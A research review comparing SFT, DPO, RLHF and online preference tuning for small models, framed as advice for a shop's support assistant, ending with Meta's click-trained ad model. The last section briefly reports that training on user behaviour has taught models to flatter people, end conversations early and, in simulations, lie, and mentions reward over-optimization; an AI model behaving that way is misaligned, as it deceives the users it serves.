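In small models, preference tuning can greatly raise the ratings that LLM judges give to chat answers. It usually changes scores on knowledge and exact instruction-following by a few points at most, and sometimes lowers them. Accuracy in mathematics and coding can rise by more when the preference pairs come from a much stronger model. DPO adds least when the pairs repeat what the model already learned in SFT. In several experiments, better SFT data helped at least as much as DPO.

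### Tasks with one right answer

Yuming Feng and Christy Yang compared SFT and DPO on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. The model had to decide whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. The training set had about 283,000 labelled pairs. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen answer and the incorrect label the rejected one. The table gives the best accuracy on 40,430 held-out pairs.

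| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO alone | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| SFT alone | 89.87% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Adding DPO to the best SFT model raised its score by 0.18 points, or about 73 examples. Feng and Yang ran each set-up only once and chose the best checkpoint on the same examples they used for their reported results, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

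The loss functions explain why the results are so close. With only two labels, if the correct one has probability p, the incorrect one has probability 1 − p. If z = log[p / (1 − p)], then p = σ(z) and the SFT loss is −log σ(z). The DPO loss printed in the paper is −log σ(β × [log p − log(1 − p)]), which equals −log σ(βz). The two losses differ only in the factor β, and both decrease as z increases. The rejected label adds no information because it can be inferred from the correct one.

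Beta changes how much weight each example has in training. Under SFT, an example the model already gets right with 90% probability has only a fifth as much weight as one at 50%. Under DPO with beta at 0.2, the value in these runs, it has 78% as much. DPO therefore keeps widening the margin on examples the model has already learned.

The printed formula also leaves out the reference model. Standard DPO uses −log σ(β × [z − z_ref]), where z_ref is the SFT model's value of z, so it measures progress from where SFT stopped. If the code matches the printed formula, the experiment tested a simpler loss than standard DPO. But including the reference wouldn't have added information about which label was right.

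Training set size and the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA mattered more than DPO in this experiment. Increasing the training set from 2,830 examples to 28,300 and then to 283,000 raised SFT accuracy from 78.7% to 83.9% and then to 88.7%. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by about 2 points. DPO helped the LoRA model more than the fully fine-tuned one, raising its accuracy from 87.70% to 88.48%, perhaps because SFT had left it more room to improve. On the sonnet-writing task, DPO's gains were no larger than the SFT model's typical variation between random seeds.

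A support reply has no single right wording, so the model can learn something from a rejected reply that it doesn't learn from the chosen one. But parts of the shop's work resemble Feng and Yang's task. If the assistant has to label each message as a delivery, return or refund question, more labelled examples will probably help more than DPO.

Even when every answer is either right or wrong, DPO can make a model more consistent. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models for formal reasoning that software can check. Its 4-billion-parameter model solved 7,213 problems at least once both with SFT alone and with DPO added. Adding DPO gained 25 other problems and lost 8. DPO improved reliability and the quality of the reasoning more consistently. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of four and a model that solves it every time both count as having solved it at least once, but a customer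 who asks only once is much more likely to get a right answer from the second.

### Chat quality, instructions and knowledge

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest public stage-by-stage scores for a model of about the shop's size. The Allen Institute for AI trained two 7-billion-parameter versions. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning first. Both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The table covers the first two stages, and each score is the average of three runs.

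| Test | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Think, SFT | Think, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat answers, LLM judge) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 77.9 | 75.9 |
| IFBench (exact instructions of unfamiliar kinds) | 27.4 | 29.3 | 30.0 | 28.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 24.7 |
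| MATH (competition mathematics) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| BFCL (choosing and calling tools) | 48.9 | 49.6 | not given | not given |

DPO nearly doubled the Instruct model's score for chat answers but barely changed its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, such as a word limit or a required format. IFEval scores typically vary by about 0.9 points from run to run, so the Instruct model's 0.3-point gain could be noise. The Think model's 2-point loss is more likely to be real.

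The 14.5-point gain on MATH is too large to come from a change in tone. In many pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, and about 27,000 of the 260,000 prompts were mathematical. With such data, the model being trained with DPO is partly learning from a stronger model. A shop that has staff compare its own model's replies shouldn't expect a similar gain in accuracy. Tool use hardly improved, and the Instruct model's preference data had no prompts from the tool-use set that SFT included. If the shop's assistant opens tickets incorrectly, the team needs examples or pairs that include those tool calls.

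A second recent model shows a similar split between chat quality and instruction following. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the chip maker AMD that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. After DPO on the preference data made for Olmo 3 Think, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 40.9 to 46.8, while its IFEval score fell from 81.5 to 77.1. Its MMLU score rose by 0.9 points and its LiveCodeBench score by 4.7.

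Liu and colleagues also ran their own tests of the SFT and DPO versions of Olmo 3 Think. They too found worse instruction following after DPO, with IFEval falling from 81.9 to 77.3. But the chat score on AlpacaEval 2 fell slightly, from 46.7 to 45.2, whereas Ettinger and colleagues had measured a gain of 6.7 points. For this model, the gain in chat evidently depends on how the test is run, and the loss in instruction following is the more dependable result.

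The loss may come from this set of pairs rather than from DPO itself. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) applied DPO to Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on two other public datasets, and instruction following was among the abilities that improved most. Scores also rose on reasoning tests and TruthfulQA. If the shop's assistant has to follow format rules, such as giving the order number in the first line, the team should include them in its test messages, because a warmer reply that breaks a rule could still win a general comparison of chat quality.

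### When further imitation makes a model worse

Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether the Think model needed preference pairs. Starting from an early 7-billion-parameter SFT model, they trained one version with more SFT on the chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and another with DPO on those answers paired with worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The averages cover ten tests.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
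| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 35.1 |
| 7B model after SFT | 70.3 |
| The same model after more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| The same model after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Further imitation lowered the score on every test, even though Qwen3 32B was a much better model. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that its answers were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. Adding the worse answers turned a loss of 5.8 points into a gain of 2.6, although IFEval still fell from 79.7 to 75.2. This extends Geng and colleagues' delta learning result to models that write out long reasoning.

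The chosen and rejected answers have to differ enough for preference tuning to help. For the Instruct model, Ettinger and colleagues first tried to improve an older preference dataset by using a stronger judge and newer models to write the answers, but the results got worse. They thought the newer models were all so capable that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. The data became useful after they included answers from weak models in every set and marked the worst answer as rejected.

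The gain from DPO also lasted through later training. After reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, the Think model averaged 74.1 if it had first been trained with DPO and 71.9 if it had not. Each figure comes from a single run.

These models had already been trained on very large SFT datasets. The public one for Olmo 3 Think has about 2.3 million examples, while the shop has 3,000. The result is a good reason to stop adding imitation data once it no longer helps, but the shop probably hasn't reached that point. It can check by comparing models trained on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 conversations, as with preference pairs.

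### Do small models lose general ability?

An early concern was that preference tuning might reduce small models' general ability. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF lowered the smallest models' scores on standard language benchmarks, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters maintained or improved theirs.

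Recent results don't show a general penalty for small models. MMLU scores rose or stayed level after DPO in both Olmo 3 models and in Instella-MoE, and DPO on judged pairs raised the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2's average score on four benchmarks. These results don't directly test the 2022 finding, because the projects used DPO rather than the older form of RLHF, and none ran one recipe across a wide range of sizes. Modern small models also have much better pretraining. Losses still occur, but they seem to depend more on the starting model and the training set-up than on size alone.

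Zeng and Huang (2026) found in *StatLLaMA* that DPO partly repaired damage from SFT. They used LoRA to specialize the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in statistics. Their best result started from the Instruct version, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They generated the preference pairs with Google's Gemini.

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Statistics exam | Science questions (ARC) |
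|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 64.4% | 37.6% | 43.6% |
| After SFT on statistics | 54.6% | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| After SFT and DPO | 59.0% | 41.5% | 41.8% |

SFT improved the model's statistics score but lowered its mathematics score by almost 10 points, and DPO recovered a little under half of that loss. On the 287-question statistics exam, DPO's gain was a single extra correct answer. DPO therefore restored some general ability without adding measurable knowledge of statistics. The model still scored lower in mathematics and science than it had before SFT.

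Gentler SFT might have avoided much of the damage. Another version, trained for one epoch of SFT instead of three and on a different mix of data, scored 58.2% in mathematics and 42.0% in science without any DPO, about the same as the model in the last row. Its statistics score was lower, at 38.7%, a difference of eight correct answers. A team that sees general ability fall after SFT should try fewer epochs before it collects preference pairs to repair the model.

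DPO lowered the mathematics score when Zeng and Huang started from the base version of Llama 3.2, which had no instruction training. The model scored 33.9% after further pretraining on statistics texts and then SFT, but DPO reduced this to 27.9%, below the base model's original 29.9%. Zeng and Huang suggest that the model didn't follow instructions well enough to learn from the preference pairs. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also lowered the score, from 36.5% to 27.0%, when they added general instruction training before the SFT. A team with little data still has good reason to start from a model that already follows instructions well.

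In the same project, three GRPO runs lowered another SFT model's mathematics score from 58.5% to between 54.0% and 57.2%. They gained at most two questions on the statistics exam, and one lost 5 points in science. DPO didn't improve that model much either, scoring 57.9% in mathematics and gaining one statistics question. Zeng and Huang never tried GRPO on the SFT models that DPO improved most, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that DPO is the better method.

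A training detail unrelated to preferences can also make DPO lower a model's accuracy. When Liu and colleagues first ran DPO on Instella-MoE, its accuracy fell below that of the SFT model. The same recipe caused no such problem in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 64 small networks called experts, and a router picks six of them for each token, alongside two that are always active.

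Training normally includes load balancing, which spreads tokens across the experts. Instella-MoE did this with a small extra loss and a bias that raised or lowered each expert's chance of selection. Liu and colleagues had set both for pretraining and SFT, which use much higher learning rates than DPO. The peak learning rate was 0.0001 for SFT and 0.00000008 for DPO. During DPO, load balancing therefore kept changing which experts processed each token, while the experts themselves hardly changed. The router's top-ranked expert came to differ from the SFT model's for 54% of tokens.

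Switching off both forms of load balancing during DPO fixed this. The first choice then differed for only 5% of tokens, and the model's average over 12 tests rose from 71.6 after SFT to 72.7 after DPO. The report gives no score for the failed run, so the size of the original loss is unknown. The shop's 8-billion-parameter model is dense, so it doesn't have this problem. A team that chooses a mixture-of-experts model should check whether its training software leaves load balancing on by default.

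### What better SFT data can do

The improvement from DPO looks smaller beside the gain Liu and colleagues got from choosing SFT data more carefully. To choose data for the last part of SFT, they had the model answer a set of test questions. A second model marked the answers and described the kind of example that would have prevented each mistake. A larger model turned these descriptions into search queries, which the researchers used to pick similar examples from a large pool.

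On 11 tests, the model trained on this selection scored 1.5 points higher than one trained on a random selection of the same size, 512,000 examples. DPO then added 0.7 points on the same tests. The selected examples had also raised the IFEval score by 4.8 points, but DPO erased nearly all of that gain. A shop can make a similar selection by hand by having staff read 200 of the SFT model's replies, sort the mistakes by type and look for past conversations in which a colleague handled those situations well.

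Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) directly compared expert-written SFT examples with preference pairs in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*. They wanted a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to answer in line with a set of principles from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Over about a year, seven experts looked for questions that language models answered badly and wrote or approved better answers. The researchers added the resulting 2,782 SFT examples and 5,386 preference pairs to a much larger general training set.

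Three senior experts then compared answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them:

| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training vs. added SFT examples | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Added SFT examples vs. added SFT examples and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The SFT examples made a large difference, although they were only about 0.1% of the SFT data. The experts may have preferred the resulting answers partly for their length, because the average answer grew from 152 to 340 words. The extra gain from the preference pairs was small enough to be due to chance, and the experts agreed with one another on this second comparison only slightly more often than expected by chance.

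The way the experts made the pairs probably limited what DPO could add. Every question in the pairs was also in the SFT data, and in 91% of the pairs the chosen answer was an expert's, so the rejected answers were almost the only new information. Many of the rejected answers came from other models, and contained mistakes that this model may rarely have made. All three models were also trained with DPO on about 190,000 general pairs, so the experiment measures only what specialized pairs add, not the full effect of preference tuning.

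The shop would be in a similar position if it used staff corrections first as SFT examples and then as the chosen answers in its preference pairs. It would learn more from pairs collected after SFT, because the rejected replies would show which faults remained.

Improvements to SFT often carry through to the final model. *Fixing It in Post* built a better SFT data mixture for Llama 3.1 8B and found that the mixture's advantage remained after DPO. Ettinger and colleagues raised an early Instruct model's average score by 3.3 points, before any preference tuning, just by starting its SFT from the Think model's SFT version.

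The SFT learning rate can matter too. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) lowered it without changing the preference tuning settings. The SFT models improved only moderately, but after preference tuning with SimPO, scores were about 5 points higher for Llama 3 8B and 6 points higher for Mistral than with the higher rate. The SFT model that scores best before preference tuning may therefore not be the best starting point. A team that has the resources should run preference tuning on two or three SFT versions and compare the results.

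### Which models and behaviours gain most

Preference tuning tends to raise chat-quality scores most for models whose chat answers start out weak. On AlpacaEval 2, Olmo 3 Instruct started at 21.8 and gained 21.5 points, while Olmo 3 Think started at 43.9 and gained 6.7. The large ArenaHard gains that Gorbatovski and colleagues reported also came from a model that started very low. Many open instruction-tuned models have already been through preference tuning, so general preference pairs are likely to add less to them than to a model that has had only SFT.

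Preference tuning most improves behaviours that the model already shows some of the time, such as opening a refund request instead of claiming to have paid the refund. A model that was not trained on the shop's new exchange policy needs the policy in its prompt, or SFT examples that apply it.

When either method might fix a fault, the shop can compare them fairly by using the same corrected replies for both. It trains one copy of the model with SFT on the corrections and another with DPO on pairs that match each correction with the original faulty reply. It then counts false refund claims in each copy's replies to the same held-out messages. If the counts are about equal, the rejected replies added little, and SFT is the simpler choice.

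## Does RLHF give better results than DPO?

RLHF usually gives somewhat better results than DPO trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. Much of its advantage comes from training on the model's own new answers, which DPO can also do. In one test on an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO with fresh answers did about as well as reinforcement learning, and both did much better than DPO with fixed answers. The choice of preference data has often mattered more than the choice of method.

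### Two differences in one comparison

Unlike ordinary DPO, RLHF as used for InstructGPT has a separate reward model and trains the policy on answers it has just generated. Researchers can change either feature without the other, so a test of PPO against DPO doesn't show which one caused a difference in results.

| Method | Separate reward model or judge? | When does the policy write new answers? |
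|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (offline) DPO | No | Never |
| DPO with labels from a reward model | Yes | Never |
| Repeated DPO | Yes, or staff | Between rounds of training |
| Semi-online DPO | Yes | Every few updates |
| Online DPO | Yes | At every update |
| RLHF with PPO or GRPO | Yes | At every update, or nearly so |

It is not obvious why a separate reward model should help. If it learns from the same pairs that DPO would use, it can't hold more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and sampling new answers adds none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tested several explanations and found most support for one that depends on answers being easier to judge than to write. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the pairs, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well by that rule. In the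 shop's case, it is easy to check whether a reply claims a refund that the order record doesn't show, but the policy has to avoid the claim in thousands of differently worded replies. If this explanation is right, online training should help less on tasks where a good answer is as hard to recognize as to write.

### How fixed data fall behind the model

Suppose the shop's SFT model writes four replies to each of 500 refund messages. Of these 2,000 replies, 600 falsely claim a refund and 20 promise a free replacement. The team makes pairs from them and runs DPO. False refund claims fall from 30% of replies to 3%, but promises of a replacement rise from 1% to 10%. The old replies contain only 20 examples of this second fault, while 2,000 new ones would contain about 200. Training longer on the old pairs would mostly teach the model to avoid false refund claims, which it already rarely makes.

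The KL penalty also works differently in the two methods. RLHF calculates it on answers the current policy writes, so the penalty grows as soon as the policy starts promising replacements more often. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the answers in its preference pairs. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that any policy that is optimal under RLHF with a fitted reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but a policy that minimizes the DPO loss may not be optimal under RLHF. In their example, a policy that minimizes the DPO loss puts 90% of its probability on an answer that the reference model never writes, which the KL penalty in RLHF would rule out.

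Theory also suggests that fresh answers can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If the SFT model writes the ideal reply once in 1,000 attempts, staff will rarely see it in a comparison. If a round of training makes that reply ten times as likely, the next batch of samples is much more useful. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that samples only from the starting model needs exponentially more data than DPO on fresh answers. The proof doesn't show how large the gap is for a support assistant.

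### Comparisons from 2024

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the methods on Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO, whose reward model was trained on the same pairs. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness.

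The choice of data made a much larger difference than the choice between PPO and DPO. Models trained with DPO on 14 different datasets had average scores ranging from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. The worst result came from a set of votes by users of a public chatbot site, and the best from AI-written answers that GPT-4 had rated separately on several qualities. A team that used PPO with poor data could easily get worse results than one that used DPO with good data.

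The 0.7-point average probably understates PPO's advantage for chat, because it includes knowledge tests that neither method changed much. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO led by 3.4 points. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which averaged 61.3 after SFT, 64.1 after DPO and 64.9 after PPO. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the PPO score to 65.8. But PPO was also easier to get wrong. When the researchers included more mathematics and coding in its prompts, the score fell to 58.9, below that of the SFT model.

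Xu and colleagues found a larger advantage for PPO in dialogue. With 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and judged the rest ties. Repeating DPO on new answers labelled by a reward model narrowed the gap to 36% against 28%. Neither method helped a 7-billion-parameter model on introductory programming problems, where test cases could check the code: it solved 30.0% after SFT, 29.4% after PPO and 20.9% after repeated DPO. With 13 billion parameters, PPO raised the SFT score from 33.7% to 36.4%, while repeated DPO scored 33.0%.

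Those PPO results took careful tuning. On the same problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% after SFT but 18.0% after PPO with basic settings. Normalizing the advantages, using much larger batches and gradually updating the reference model raised the PPO score to 44.4%. Some earlier results in DPO's favour may therefore reflect badly tuned PPO.

### Fresh answers or a separate reward model?

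Later experiments changed one thing at a time. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the source of the labels fixed and varied how recent the answers were. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ran separate experiments on chat and mathematics. For chat, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored every answer, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer.

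The starting model wrote all the answers for offline DPO. The semi-online runs updated the copy of the model that writes answers only every few training steps, and the online runs updated it at every step. For the two chat tests, the table shows results with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard | MATH500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
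| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Offline DPO used the same source of labels, so its lower scores must come mainly from training on older answers. Online DPO and GRPO each led on one of the chat tests and scored nearly the same in mathematics, so reinforcement learning had no clear advantage once both methods used new answers. Semi-online DPO came close to them on most tests, and it scored 58.9 in mathematics even when updating only every 100 steps.

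Fresh answers also seem to reduce likelihood displacement. Lanchantin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term on the chosen answer didn't improve online or semi-online DPO in mathematics. They explain that the chosen answers' probabilities hadn't fallen much without it.

During online training on chat, answers grew longer because the reward model favoured length, so the researchers had to correct for length when choosing which saved copy of the model to keep. Online DPO on chat alone cut the MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and maths together avoided this loss, and the model scored 57.3 on MATH500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2. If the shop trains online with a reward for tone, it should include prompts that test policy and order details in the same run.

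Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran the opposite test, keeping the answers fixed and adding a separate reward model. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy, 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, and was trained on the same pairs, so it added no outside information. Their method, DP3O, uses the reward model to estimate the probability that each chosen answer is the better one, and puts that probability in the DPO loss. A larger "gold" reward model judged the results. Each win rate below is the average of two comparisons, one with the SFT model's answers and one with the preferred answers in the dataset.

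| Method | Win rate with clean labels | With 30% of labels flipped | With 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O (reward model, no new answers) | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Repeated DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, the separate reward model alone closed about half of the gap between offline and repeated DPO. One likely reason is that a single score per answer is harder to overfit than DPO's token-by-token implicit reward. When the researchers assigned labels at random, only the implicit reward could memorize them.

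Repeated training can go wrong when labels are noisy. With 45% of labels flipped, the reward model was so poor that every round of repeated DPO made the policy worse. The policy's win rate against the SFT model was 24% after the first round and 17% after the third, while offline DPO stayed at 52%. The shop's refund labels should be far more accurate than that, but its tone labels may not be, so the team should retest the judge before each round.

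### Very small models and fixed formats

Online training works only if the model sometimes writes a good answer. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods on Qwen 2.5 models using school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO got 58.0% of answers right, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. At 0.5 billion, GRPO scored 32.5% and DPO 34.0%, although GRPO cost 46 times as much.

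Li suggests that the larger model wrote enough correct solutions to learn from. GRPO compared four answers to each question. If a model has a 20% chance of getting a question right, all four answers will be wrong 41% of the time, and comparing them won't show which to prefer. With a 31% chance, this happens 23% of the time.

At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO's advantage over DPO nearly disappeared on the harder MATH problems, where GRPO scored 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. Two other versions of GRPO did much worse than DPO on the school problems, scoring 39.6% and 5.2%. The study included no online runs at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the advantage grows with model size.

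Training on fresh answers has a clearer benefit when a product needs a fixed output format. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports that offline DPO with a low beta broke the required format, while GRPO kept it in 100% of test answers even with beta at zero. During GRPO training, each malformed answer the model wrote immediately received a reward of −1. Offline DPO corrects a formatting mistake only if its pairs already include it. If the shop's assistant opens tickets in a structured format, a program could check each one in the same way.

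### Online DPO in Ministral 3

Mistral AI used online DPO for its Ministral 3 models, which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For the versions that answers users directly, this stage followed SFT. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which one update goes like this:

1. The current policy writes two answers to the same prompt at temperature 0.7. A temperature below 1 favours likely tokens, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 get about 0.88 and 0.12. The policy can call tools while it writes.
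2. A pairwise reward model reads the conversation and both answers, then estimates the probability that each is the better one.
3. If an answer has fallen into an endless loop, the software marks it as the loser.
4. The policy trains on the pair with a version of the DPO loss that uses these probabilities, and the updated policy writes the next answers.

Ordinary DPO uses hard labels, which treat the chosen answer as certainly better. Soft labels keep the reward model's uncertainty. If p is the probability that the first answer is better, and m is its implicit reward minus the second answer's, the usual loss with soft labels is

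loss = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

The loss is lowest when σ(m) equals p. If p is 0.7, training aims for a margin of 0.85 and reduces the margin if it goes higher. With a hard label, training would keep increasing the margin. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, p is 0.5 and the target margin is zero, so training doesn't teach the language model to prefer either answer.

Soft labels help only if the probabilities are realistic. Mistral therefore adjusted the reward model's temperature. For example, if a reward model assigns 95% probability to choices that are right only 80% of the time, dividing its log-odds by 2.1 lowers that probability to 80%. Mistral also rescaled the loss to make training less sensitive to beta.

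The rule about endless answers addresses a fault that fixed pairs can miss. A dataset of finished answers has no examples of a model repeating itself forever, so offline DPO has no such answers to make less likely. In online DPO, an endless answer is marked as rejected as soon as the policy produces it. Mistral reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than both SFT and offline DPO, but the paper gives no scores for that comparison.

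The results for Ministral's reasoning models were less consistent. After SFT and GRPO, these models were weaker in ordinary conversation than at solving problems. Mistral applied online DPO as a last step, removing the written reasoning before the reward model compared the answers. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models improved substantially on chat benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks, but it did better in Mistral's internal human evaluation, so Mistral released the version trained with online DPO.

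Public benchmarks may have missed an improvement that people noticed, or the gain may have been specific to Mistral's own evaluation. *Ministral 3* also notes that the 3-billion-parameter model was more sensitive to training settings, so better settings might have helped. A team with a model of that size can't assume that a recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model will transfer, and it should have staff compare replies even if benchmark scores don't change.

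### Simplicity, ceiling and a middle course

DPO's main advantage is that a team can experiment quickly. With a fixed dataset, it can change the preference pairs, retrain and see the effect, without having to rule out a reward model or sampling setting as the cause. Lambert considers this a good reason to use DPO even though online methods tend to do slightly better. If simpler training gives the team time for two more rounds of work on its pairs, the model could improve by more than the average 0.7 points that PPO gained over DPO in 2024.

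The argument for online training is that it can ultimately produce a better model, because the model keeps learning from its current mistakes. Lambert also expects reinforcement learning to keep its advantage as work on reasoning models makes reinforcement learning software more robust. The 2025 results support the first claim, but they indicate that the gain comes largely from training on answers newly generated by the current model, which a team can do without PPO or GRPO.

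Repeated DPO is the middle option. The shop plans to train on 500 pairs and then have the new model write the replies for the rest, which amounts to two rounds of it. Staff can do the labelling if there are only a few rounds, but more frequent updates need an automatic judge. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the answer-writing model every 5 or 10 steps in their semi-online chat runs, which lasted up to 1,500 steps. Staff would have had to label at least 150 batches for a run of that length.

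Repeated DPO may look disappointing after the first round. In the Pythia experiment with clean labels, it used a third of the prompts in each round, and its win rate rose from 41.2% to 61.8% to 72.7%. It was still behind offline DPO after two rounds. The shop should judge the method by the final model, as long as each round improves on the last.

Repeated DPO can also improve one quality without improving another. Xu and colleagues ran four rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model to make it safer. The share of safe answers rose from 86.7% after the first round to 99.9% after the third, about the same as with PPO. But its helpfulness score stayed near −3, while PPO scored between 1.7 and 4.5, depending on the SFT model it started from. A shop that repeats DPO to stop false refund claims should also check that the assistant still opens refund requests when it should.

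The team must also decide whether to update the reference model between rounds. Xu and colleagues used the previous round's model as the new reference. This lets the policy keep improving, but the KL constraint limits only how far it moves in each round. If a reply becomes 10 times more likely in each of three rounds, it ends up 1,000 times more likely than under the original SFT model. Staff should therefore compare each new version with both the SFT model and the previous version.

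## What happened when products were trained on user behaviour?

In randomized trials, models trained on clicks or emoji reactions received more of them than models trained without that data. But clicks and reactions are only loosely connected to what users need, and similar training has also taught models to flatter people, to end conversations early and, in simulations, to lie. The shop will have to decide whether to train on user behaviour as soon as its assistant goes live, because ratings and chat logs take very little effort to collect, while staff comparisons take hours.

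### Meta's advertising trial

The best evidence for a small model comes from a Meta tool that rewrites advertisers' text. An advertiser types an ad, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser can use, edit or ignore them. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write ads that more people click. They started from an SFT model that imitated ads rewritten by either a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 or contractors.

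The data for the reward model already existed, because many advertisers had tested several hand-written texts for the same ad while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. In each pair, the text with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) became the chosen one. The researchers kept only English texts with at least 2,000 views, leaving about 7 million pairs.

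The reward model picked the right text in only 57% of held-out pairs. One reason is that chance decided many of the labels. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.3% and 3.0%, the worse one will be ahead almost 30% of the time after 2,000 views each. Meta's delivery system also influences who sees which text, so the two texts in a pair may have had different audiences.

PPO then maximized

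reward − β × KL − α × length

where length is the number of tokens in the ad. The last term counteracts a tendency to write ads that are too long. If α were 0.005, for example, 40 extra tokens would have to earn an extra 0.2 in reward. PPO reliably raised the reward model's score, but after a certain point the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, a sign of over-optimization. To choose a saved copy from before that point, Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and a small round of human comparisons.

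From February to April 2024, they randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to the SFT model or to the PPO model, which they call AdLlama. These are the results after ten weeks:

| Result per advertiser | SFT model | AdLlama | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 3.1% | 3.3% | +6.7% (p = 0.0296) |
| Ad variations created | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% (p < 0.01) |

### How far the advertising result goes

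The size of the gain is uncertain, since the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Without adjustment for the advertisers' past performance, the click-through rate was 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% without it, a gain of 13%. AdLlama raised the rate in every analysis.

Better wording may not explain all of the improvement. Advertisers with AdLlama ran more variations of each ad, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing variation more often, so these advertisers had more chances of finding a good one.

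The trial also doesn't show that PPO is the best way to use click data, because the SFT model wasn't trained on any. A fairer test would have included SFT on the most-clicked texts, or DPO on the same 7 million pairs. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) comes closer, because it tested models that suggest queries to users, and its SFT model also learned from user behaviour. SFT raised click-through by 27% over a prompted model, and GRPO raised it by a further 13.0% (p = 0.006). Reinforcement learning therefore helped, but more of the gain came from SFT on user behaviour data.

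Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a substitute for purchases, which they considered too rare to train on. An ad that exaggerates a discount might attract more clicks but disappoint more buyers. The trial measured clicks, views and the number of ads, but not whether the ads were accurate, so it doesn't show that the model became better behaved.

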